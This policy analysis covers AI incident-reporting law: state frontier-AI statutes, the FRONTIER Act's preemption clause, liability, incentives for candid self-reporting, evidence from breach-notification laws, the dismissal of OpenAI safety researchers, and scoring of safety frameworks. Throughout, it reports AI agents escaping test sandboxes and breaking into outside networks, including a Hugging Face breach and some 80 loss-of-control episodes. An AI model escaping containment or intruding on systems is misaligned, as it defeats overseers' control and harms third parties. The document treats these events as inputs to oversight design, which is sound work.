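Ziosi and colleagues see California's SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, including federal ones, and it has already produced some evidence. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complied with the law by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms. This suggests that a duty to publish achieves little unless someone can set minimum contents, as the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary do. The Hugging Face breach then showed that the threshold for reporting incidents was too high.

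The three state laws differ in ways that could be worth comparing. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and that New York and Illinois can fine repeat violators up to $3 million. New York's law also lets the state write more detailed rules. In a few years, it may be possible to see whether the shorter deadline produces worse reports or whether Illinois's audits find anything.

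However, the states share one definition of a critical safety incident, so they aren't experimenting on the most important point. Several bodies protect against error only if they don't all make the same error. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. A consensus is convenient for the companies, but it leaves less to learn from comparing the states.

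Utah nearly took a different approach with HB 286, which would have required incident reports, required child protection plans for large chatbots, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator and could try again.

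More states may follow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests the states may act faster than Congress.

States have limited capacity, though. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a complicated technical audit programme for companies based elsewhere, or that New York's financial regulator can match the rigour of the Commerce Department. States are probably better suited to trying out definitions and deadlines, which are easy to change, than to investigating how a model escaped.

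### Relying on lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make developers liable for what they build. He urged both houses of Congress not to exempt them, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Bessent had earlier helped develop the plan for a FINRA-style regulator, so he evidently doesn't think liability alone is enough. But liability has advantages for anyone who distrusts a single body, because it needs no new agency or list of reportable events, and the industry can't capture every court and every possible plaintiff. It also gives companies a reason to worry about dangers that no regulator has thought of.

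Bessent's position conflicts directly with Ball's, since Ball would offer protection from some lawsuits in exchange for accepting oversight. It conflicts less clearly with Dario Amodei's request a few days before the hearing, which FedScoop describes as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. That is far from the "blank check on liability" that Bessent warned against. OpenAI, however, had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

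In its comments on a developer's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm is what would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. It criticizes the blueprint for stating this as a principle without turning it into a workable standard. The draft SAFE AI Act, which goes further, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That description fits the Hugging Face breach well.

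Lawsuits, though, have serious gaps as a source of safety information. A near miss leaves nobody with damages to claim, so the escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the breach would not have led to a case. When there is a case, the evidence may take years to come out, and the parties can settle in private, so competitors may not learn that their sandboxes have the same hole. Liability may still make developers more careful, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

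### What a national law would displace

Whether states can keep experimenting depends on how far federal law preempts, or displaces, their own laws. Congress rejected very broad preemption in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have since worked on narrower versions.

| Version | State laws it would displace | Duration |
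|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act | Those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years |
| July 2026 FRONTIER Act | Those imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in safety transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | No end date |
| Trahan's November 2026 revision | Those less protective than the federal law | No end date announced |

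The July version kept generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own use of AI. Its effect on existing frontier laws is less clear. The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. But the text bars "new" obligations, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes it as stopping states from passing new laws. Courts would have had to decide whether the existing laws survived.

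The July clause would also have blocked state reporting requirements that the bill didn't replace. The text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan bars states from regulating the reporting of a "material failure of a safety mitigation" or any other event in a model's development that bears on its potential for catastrophic harm. The bill's own list of reportable incidents is much shorter. If a developer's filters had failed without any loss of control, the bill wouldn't have required a report, and a state couldn't have introduced a requirement to file one. California's November proposal to widen its reporting duty could have been blocked for the same reason. The clause would also have protected every AI developer from such state requirements, including developers too small to have duties under the bill.

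Supporters of a single rule mostly argue from cost and consistency. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. When deadlines differ by state, a company in an emergency has to spend time working out whom to tell and when. The industry group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence about three laws that cover a handful of frontier developers.

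A better argument is that only the federal government has the capacity to regulate this technology in detail. Bullock makes that argument but still thinks the June draft would have done more harm than good, because it would have blocked laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. If Congress preempted them and then failed to update its own law, the country could be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026. Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

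The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which welcomed the July bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. This request seems hard to dispute, since the Under Secretary might have missed the 180-day deadline for writing the replacements.

Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

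The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law this way.

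For now, debate in Congress has shifted in favour of state authority. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revision would all leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed, and Trahan had not released the full text of the revision by 29 November.

A federal floor also raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state required developers to report every near miss but gave them 30 days. Its definition of a reportable incident would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, but its deadline would be looser. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring developers to follow the stricter version of each duty.

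### One report, several recipients

Several bodies can work within one system. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes a "federated" framework in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and different agencies or private organisations adapt them to their own fields. This hybrid framework would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All of them would use a standard classification of incidents, with room for the needs of each field. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

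Including the public would help with events that developers don't notice or don't admit. Hugging Face, which detected the attack on its servers before OpenAI did, could have filed the first report under this framework.

Under the framework, a company can report an event without knowing which agency should hear about it. The National Response Center already makes this possible for pollution in the United States. A company that spills a reportable quantity of oil or a hazardous chemical must call the Center immediately. Coast Guard staff answer at any hour, write down the details and pass them to the federal officials responsible for that place and type of spill. The Center doesn't clean up the spill or punish the company. Companies must still separately notify state and local emergency authorities of many chemical releases.

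An AI version could have sent one report of the Hugging Face breach to several places. Details of the flaw in the package software would have gone to CISA, which, with the Treasury, already oversees Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and patching software vulnerabilities. CAISI would have received the account of how the agents behaved, and any state with a reporting law could have received a copy. California is partly prepared for this because SB 53 lets the state accept a federal report in place of its own.

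But a chemical spill is easier to classify than a model's behaviour, because the caller usually knows what leaked and roughly how much. When OpenAI first identified its agents as the intruders, it misunderstood what they were trying to do. An intake desk that sorted reports too confidently would send some to the wrong agency, so the desk should probably copy any serious report to all the agencies at first and let them decide which one leads.

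### Choosing a recipient and spotting a pattern

A developer that can choose where to report can pick the most lenient recipient, while requiring it to report to every recipient produces duplicate reports of the same event. Any system with several recipients has to deal with both problems, and fixing one can easily make the other worse.

The Cato Institute concedes that its plan could lead to forum shopping, where developers seek out the evaluator they expect to be easiest, and to a race towards weaker standards. Its remedy is CAISI's minimum standard. A simpler remedy for incident reports is to let the intake desk, rather than the developer, decide where a report belongs. That wouldn't help with a market of verifiers, because each developer still picks its own. The government could assign verifiers instead, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve them.

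Duplicate reports are a smaller burden than the industry suggests, because a company that spends billions of dollars on AI can fill in four short forms. They do more harm by distorting the data. If California, New York, Illinois and the EU each received a report of the same escape and published only anonymised totals, a reader who added them up would count four escapes. A shared case number would prevent this, and a single portal could assign one automatically.

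The hardest problem with having several bodies is spotting patterns across companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had systems that got into other organisations' networks. If each company had reported only to its own verifier, each verifier would have seen one company's failures and might have blamed them on that company's mistakes. Anyone who saw all the failures would have suspected a weakness in how the whole industry tests its agents. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare, and it expects similar problems if AI reporting relies on separate state or sector rules.

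Somebody therefore has to see all the reports, but it need not be a single body. CAISI, CISA and an independent investigator could each hold a full copy, so that if one ignored a warning, another might not. Every extra copy would give spies another target, so the number would have to stay small. The other bodies holding copies would also need some power to respond. Under the July FRONTIER Act, they could have recognised an imminent catastrophe and told Congress, but only the Secretary of Commerce could have ordered the developer to stop.

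## Do competing firms report candidly, and what do compulsion and penalties change?

Supporters of these designs disagree about principles, and they also make different factual assumptions about whether competing companies will report their failures candidly, whether anyone can compare the reports, whether a coordinating body raises its members' standards, and what rivals can safely tell each other. Candour matters to the other three because a common form or an expert committee is of little use if companies don't file reports.

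### A game with five firms

Suppose five developers each have one failure they could report. Reporting it harms the developer by 3 units, through legal risk, embarrassment and the help it gives competitors. The report benefits each of the other four by 1 unit, because they can check for the same fault.

| Rivals that report | Developer's result if it reports | Its result if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
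| None | −3 | 0 |
| Two | −1 | 2 |
| All four | 1 | 4 |

If everyone reports, everyone ends up 1 unit better off. But whatever its rivals do, a developer does 3 units better by staying silent, so nobody reports.

Some evidence suggests that people in the field see a shared gain of this kind. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked sharing information and incident reports as the second most important way to make AI more secure. But a firm may want everyone to share and still be unwilling to go first.

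Kolt and colleagues propose giving reports only to companies that file them, which would change the game. A developer that stays silent while the other four report would then get nothing instead of 4, so it does better by reporting and getting 1. But a company that reports alone still loses 3, so the companies would have to start together. And if one of the five stays out, each remaining member receives three reports, which only offset the 3 it loses by reporting. The planned Standards Authority could have this problem, because its first round of assessments probably won't include Meta. The numbers are invented, but any sharing club becomes less valuable to its members with each company that stays out, while the burden of reporting stays the same.

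Repeated dealings could also encourage reporting. A developer that withholds a report gets 4 instead of 1 that time, but it loses more than it gained in the long run if its rivals respond by permanently cutting it off. This only works if rivals notice the withholding, which is difficult because a developer that hides its failures looks the same as one that has none.

A law can make a company lose more by staying silent than the 3 it loses by reporting. It can also reduce the loss from reporting, because no company stands out when all of them have to report. If that loss fell from 3 to 2, a smaller penalty would be enough. But a penalty works only if the authorities have some chance of finding out what the company didn't report.

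### How large a discount for confessing

In Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) model, from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, an authority catches a violator with probability *p* and imposes a fine *s*. A violator who confesses before being caught pays a smaller charge *r* for certain. A violator who cares only about money confesses when *r* is no more than the expected fine, *p* × *s*.

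If a company that hides a violation has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined $10 million, staying silent costs it $2 million on average. A charge of just under $2 million for those that confess therefore makes reporting worthwhile. A company still expects to pay nearly $2 million for a violation, so it has almost as much reason to avoid one as before. The authority also saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and companies that dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay.

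A full pardon would also produce confessions, but it would remove the deterrent, because in the model anyone who stood to gain from a harmful act would commit it and then confess. Kaplow and Shavell show that the same reasoning applies when an act only risks causing harm, as when a factory takes too few precautions against a leak. An AI developer with a weak sandbox is closer to this second case.

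The discount needed is *s* × (1 − *p*), or $8 million in this example. If the chance of detection were 90 per cent, $1 million would be enough. The largest discounts should therefore go to companies that come forward before anyone suspects them. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the theory. It promptly admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had already announced, but kept quiet for weeks about the German website, where there had been no such announcement. The company was more candid when it was more likely to be found out, although two cases can't establish a motive.

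Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts are often too small. They also point out that violators may underestimate their chance of being caught, know that it is low, or not realise that they have done anything reportable. The last problem matters a lot in AI, because a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, however large the discount.

The basic model also treats the chance of detection as set by the authority, but a developer can lower it by keeping fewer logs. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace agents to whoever runs them. Both measures would make failing to report riskier, even if fines stayed the same.

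### When bad publicity costs more than the fine

The calculation changes if a company also loses business when the public learns of a failure. Suppose this loss is $5 million, whether the news comes from the company's own report or from an investigator. Reporting then costs $5 million even if the authority does not fine a company for a failure it reports. Staying silent costs 20 per cent of $15 million, or $3 million.

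If *L* is the lost business, the charge for confessing can be no more than *ps* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Here that is minus $2 million, so the government would have to pay the company to report. A free pardon is enough only if the lost business is $2.5 million or less. The next table shows three ways to make reporting worthwhile again, all with no charge for confessing.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
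|---|---|---|
| Public reports, 20% chance of detection, $10 million fine | $5 million | $3 million |
| The same, but reports stay confidential | Nothing | $3 million |
| Public reports, but a 40% chance of detection | $5 million | $6 million |
| Public reports, but a $25 million fine | $5 million | $6 million |

Confidentiality does the most to encourage reporting. If it holds, reporting is still worthwhile for the company with a charge of up to $3 million. But with a charge of $2 million, reporting stops being worthwhile once the company sees more than a 20 per cent chance that its name will leak. Keeping the risk that low is hard when readers have only about five laboratories to guess from.

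Existing fines look weak by this measure. California fines a company at most $1 million for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $200,000 for a company with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would count each day separately, so a month of silence could bring a fine of $30 million, or an expected fine of $6 million at the same chance of detection.

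Nobody knows how much business a developer would lose. Research on data breaches suggests the damage can be brief. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) cites a study in which share prices dipped slightly after companies announced a breach and then recovered quickly. An AI developer may have more to fear, since news of an escape could lead a government to delay the developer's next model.

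A safe harbour is a legal promise to waive some or all penalties for someone who reports in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements. To change a developer's decision about whether to report, a safe harbour would have to protect it from the reporting body's fines, keep its name confidential, and keep the report out of other regulators' cases and private lawsuits. A promise by the Commerce Department alone wouldn't stop a state attorney general from suing.

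The promise should also lapse if the company leaves out important facts or reports only after an investigator has contacted it. For incidents that hurt outsiders, a reduced penalty is better than a pardon, because a pardon would give developers less reason to build secure sandboxes. For near misses, however, Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting one, since it did no harm. Kaplow and Shavell's model probably understates the case for leniency here, because it counts mainly the savings in enforcement and not what other companies learn from a report.

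### Evidence from breach-notification laws

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data. Researchers can compare these laws because their details and effective dates differ. Kesari used about 20 years of identity theft complaints collected by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari constructed a weighted average of states without it that matched the adopting state's complaint rates before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after adoption.

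| Provision | Change in identity-theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell the people affected | −5.55% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator as well | −9.58% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.32% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.40% |
| Duty to report when a thief takes encrypted data along with the key | −11.46% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.91% |

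Wei and Heim cite slightly larger effects from this research. They say that notifying a regulator reduced complaints about data breaches by 10.1 per cent and that closing the encryption loophole reduced them by 13.1 per cent. The published article gives the lower figures, and both concern identity theft.

The result for notifying regulators is encouraging for anyone who wants a reporting body, and it has some independent support. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which used ordinary regression on data up to 2015, also linked notifying regulators with less identity theft. But it linked encryption rules and time limits with more identity theft, the opposite of what Kesari found. The loophole figure therefore deserves less confidence than the figure for regulators, even though it is larger. Studies of the basic laws disagree. Greenwood and Vaaler found that these laws had no effect on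 identity theft or the number of breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, used data from 2002 to 2009 and found a 5.7 per cent fall in identity theft caused by breaches. According to Kesari, the 2011 journal version puts the fall at about 6.1 per cent. Kesari's own estimate for the basic duty is close to both figures.

The data have weaknesses too. Many victims never complain, and attorneys general in about half the states send complaints directly to the federal database, which may over-represent those states. Kesari also left out some laws, including California's from 2003, because there were too few earlier years of data for comparison.

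More importantly, the study measures harm to consumers, not companies' candour. Identity theft could fall even if companies hid half their breaches, as long as disclosing the other half led people to protect themselves. Kesari can't isolate the cause but thinks self-protection, such as freezing one's credit, matters more than companies' fear of embarrassment. If that is right, an AI reporting law would do much less good when the agency files reports without warning anyone who could act on them.

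The rise in complaints where companies had no low-risk exemption is harder to interpret, and it may not count against making developers report near misses. Kesari suggests that an exemption may improve security because companies usually have to investigate a breach before claiming one, and because the chance to avoid a damaging announcement gives them a reason to prepare. The second reason wouldn't apply to confidential near-miss reports, which involve no public announcement. A sensible rule for AI might let a developer skip the full report of a minor event if it investigates the event and keeps a record that the reporting body can inspect.

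### Devices, birds and cars

According to an analysis cited by Wei and Heim, manufacturers file about 90 per cent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main medical-device database because the law requires them to. This figure shows where the regulator gets its information, but manufacturers could file 90 per cent of the reports and still leave most failures unreported.

They may also dominate because they hear of problems before the government. In a European Commission poll, also cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. AI developers often deal directly with their users, so they are likely to hear even more.

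Compulsory reporting usually covers only serious harm, so it misses most of the incidents that people could learn from. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm.

The best evidence that an industry can report nearly all its incidents comes from wildlife strikes, in which birds or other animals hit aircraft. Dolbeer estimated in a 2015 study that 91 per cent of strikes on American commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Wei and Heim say most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff file 7 per cent of the reports and add information to another 7 per cent that someone else also filed.

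The estimate does not show that a legal duty produced this figure. Bird strikes are also unusually easy to report. The airline is seldom to blame, a rival learns no secrets from the report, and several people may have seen the bird or the dent. In the terms of the self-reporting model, an airline loses little by confessing, and a strike it hides is likely to be detected. A developer whose agent escapes inside its own network has much to lose by reporting it, and the escape is unlikely to be detected otherwise. The useful lesson for AI is that several overlapping sources catch incidents that one would miss.

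Companies can take advantage of vague disclosure rules, as carmakers did. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had not made clear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over. According to research cited by Wei and Heim, manufacturers responded to the agency's investigations by denying that defects existed, giving misleading answers and arguing that the problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the same problems the agency had identified.

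These selected cases can't show how many carmakers behaved this way, but they do show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee candour when the company interprets it. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves AI developers similar room for interpretation, as would "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act unless the agency defined it.

### What AI developers have disclosed so far

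Developers have been more forthcoming than the five-firm game predicts. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let outsiders investigate, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own the same summer. This may be because an admission is less damaging when other companies are making one too, or because the publicity made every developer check its logs.

Publicly known incidents are still a poor guide to how many have occurred. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).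 The state also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these episodes had not been public (Inc. Russia, 2026).

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had notified the affected organisations. He added that the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the victims, which is an important kind of candour. But victims can repair only their own systems, and rivals running similar tests also need to know about the escape.

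Legal compulsion hasn't produced a full account either, if the state is right. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September. The office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, The Vanguard USA reports. A number that OpenAI admitted now supports the state's case against it, so another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count. Yet if admitting a failure always prevented a lawsuit, a careless developer could escape the consequences by confessing. A limited safe harbour would avoid both results, but none was available to OpenAI.

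This record shows that voluntary disclosure left out serious incidents, at least for a time. We can't tell from it what share of incidents developers disclose, because nobody outside the companies knows the total. We also can't tell what a well-drafted duty to report would achieve, because California's definition excluded even the Hugging Face breach. Researchers will struggle to repeat Kesari's comparison between states, because the same few developers will be subject to the California, New York and Illinois laws, and each is likely to adopt one set of practices nationwide.

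### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's employees notice its failures and decide what to tell managers or outside investigators, and they may have more to lose than the company does. The reasoning so far has left this out by treating each company as a single decision-maker.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September 2026, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with the outsider to disappear. OpenAI fired them a week later, shortly before the dispute became public in October. Balesni says the suspected leaker was Ryan Greenblatt,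 who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the press.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that staff didn't have approval to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

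The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation and had argued internally that METR needed more access. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI said the access itself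 was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. OpenAI is entitled to protect its designs and may know things about the case that it can't fairly disclose, but its public explanation is too vague to show other employees what they must avoid.

That vagueness matters for reporting even if the dismissals were justified. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had already said they were afraid to talk to third parties. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, and nobody has measured whether its staff now tell investigators less. Still, an employee who doesn't know what the rules allow has good reason to share less than they permit. In a letter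 to OpenAI's safety bodies, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

Fining a company for failing to report wouldn't remove this fear, and might make managers more anxious about what their staff say. Employees need their own legal protection when they speak to a reporting body or an accredited investigator, and written rules about what they may share. Anthropic has taken a step towards such rules in an agreement that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems. The company says its employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. The exception is understandable, but the researchers OpenAI dismissed were most worried about new architectures, which they feared would make models' reasoning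 harder to monitor. An investigator at Anthropic might not hear about such a change from the people building it.

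## Can reports from different developers be made comparable?

Stronger penalties and better protection for employees might bring in more reports, but even honest reports can be impossible to compare. Suppose two developers each test how often a new model escapes from a sandbox. One runs 1,000 attempts and reports 30 escapes, while the other runs 50 and reports none. Nobody could rank the two models from these reports, because a model that escapes 3 per cent of the time still has about a 22 per cent chance of never escaping in 50 attempts (0.97 to the power of 50).

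### Definitions, fields and measurements

A reporting body can standardise reports at three levels. It can set definitions and thresholds, so that companies agree on what counts as an escape and how serious it must be to report. It can set the fields on a form, so that every report covers the same information. Or it can set the methods of measurement, so that every developer runs the same test under the same conditions. In the example, the developers' figures would still be misleading if they shared a definition of "escape" and a box marked "escape rate" but not a method of measurement. Letting one model use better tools, or switching off its safeguards, would distort the comparison further.

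Conflicting definitions also make reports hard to compare, even when they cover the same events. Two public databases, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, collect press reports of AI failures. The AIAAIC Repository had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, and the AI Incident Database had 547 incidents in September 2023. The AIAAIC also counts controversies, which presumably explains part of the gap. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, point out that the two databases define harm in conflicting ways and record different information about each incident, so researchers can't easily combine them.

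A common form restricts a company least. Filling it in takes staff time, and the company can no longer skip an awkward question. A common definition restricts it more, because the company loses the power to decide that an embarrassing event wasn't an incident. But neither changes how the company builds or tests its models. A prescribed method of measurement does. It uses up the company's computing power and engineers' time, and may keep them running an outdated test when they have a better one. It therefore limits a company's freedom most. (A threshold at which a company must stop training would limit it even more, but that is a rule about conduct and not about reporting.)

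Experts also agree least about methods of measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about managing the risks of frontier AI and attributes it to the pace of technical change. A body that prescribed one test today could easily choose badly. A less intrusive option is to let each developer choose its own test but require it to report the conditions, such as the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. With that information, readers would at least have known not to compare the two escape rates.

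### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

Safety frameworks show how much developers' documents differ when each company writes its own. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company says how much risk it is willing to accept from each kind of danger. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

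| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest-scoring company | Score from combining the best provisions of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8 per cent. Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The last column is more informative, because it shows that a company could score three times the median by adopting what its competitors have already written. The gap between the median and combined scores is widest in governance, where companies could copy mature practices from other industries. In analysing risks, even the combined score is only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody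 has worked out how to do it well.

The frameworks would be hard to compare even if they all scored the same. Most companies track between two and four kinds of danger, and few explain why they left the others out. Only Google DeepMind covers all four that the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cohere excludes the risk that models replicate themselves, arguing that the research on it is immature. All 12 companies score below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they accept, and many use words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a company's standard can loosen because a rival has released something dangerous.

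The scoring has limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. It rewards companies for writing a commitment down, so a company could score well by setting a precise threshold that is far too high. It also doesn't show whether companies keep their commitments. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model report, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The scores also involve judgement. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it, but they work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

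Small differences in rank mean very little. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch looks at a company's safety practices more broadly, whereas Stelling and colleagues assess only the commitments in its framework. Anyone ranking developers has to decide first what the ranking should measure.

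Stelling and colleagues left out model reports, partly because their depth varies even between models from the same company. These reports contain the test results that a regulator would most like to compare, but they are the least consistent documents. The frameworks are also hard to follow over time. Some companies have weakened their commitments, and without a record of changes outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or backs away from a commitment. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to log how and why they change each framework and model report.

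### The common forms on offer

Governments don't need to invent a form, because international bodies and the EU have already written several.

| Form | What a report describes | Questions | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework for AI incidents | One incident or hazard | 29 fields, seven of them required | Anyone, if a country adopts it |
| G7 Hiroshima Process framework | An organisation's safety practices | 39 questions in the first version, mostly open-ended | Any organisation in the AI business, voluntarily |
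| EU template for serious incidents | One serious incident | Nine items, mostly descriptive | Developers whose models carry systemic risk |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built its incident form from existing ones. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible fields from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that seemed useful for understanding an incident. The required fields are a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Many fields have a fixed list of answers so that a computer can count the responses.

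The date, the name of the AI system and the company that built it are all optional, which is strange for a safety form. Leaving them optional makes some sense when a member of the public reports something seen from outside, but a developer knows all three. Perset and colleagues say that countries may make more fields compulsory to suit their own purposes, and a body that collects reports from frontier developers should do so.

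The Hiroshima framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, is closer to a safety framework than to an incident report. Companies use it to describe how they find risks, secure their models and handle incidents. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 submissions received by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other web pages, which the company can later change.

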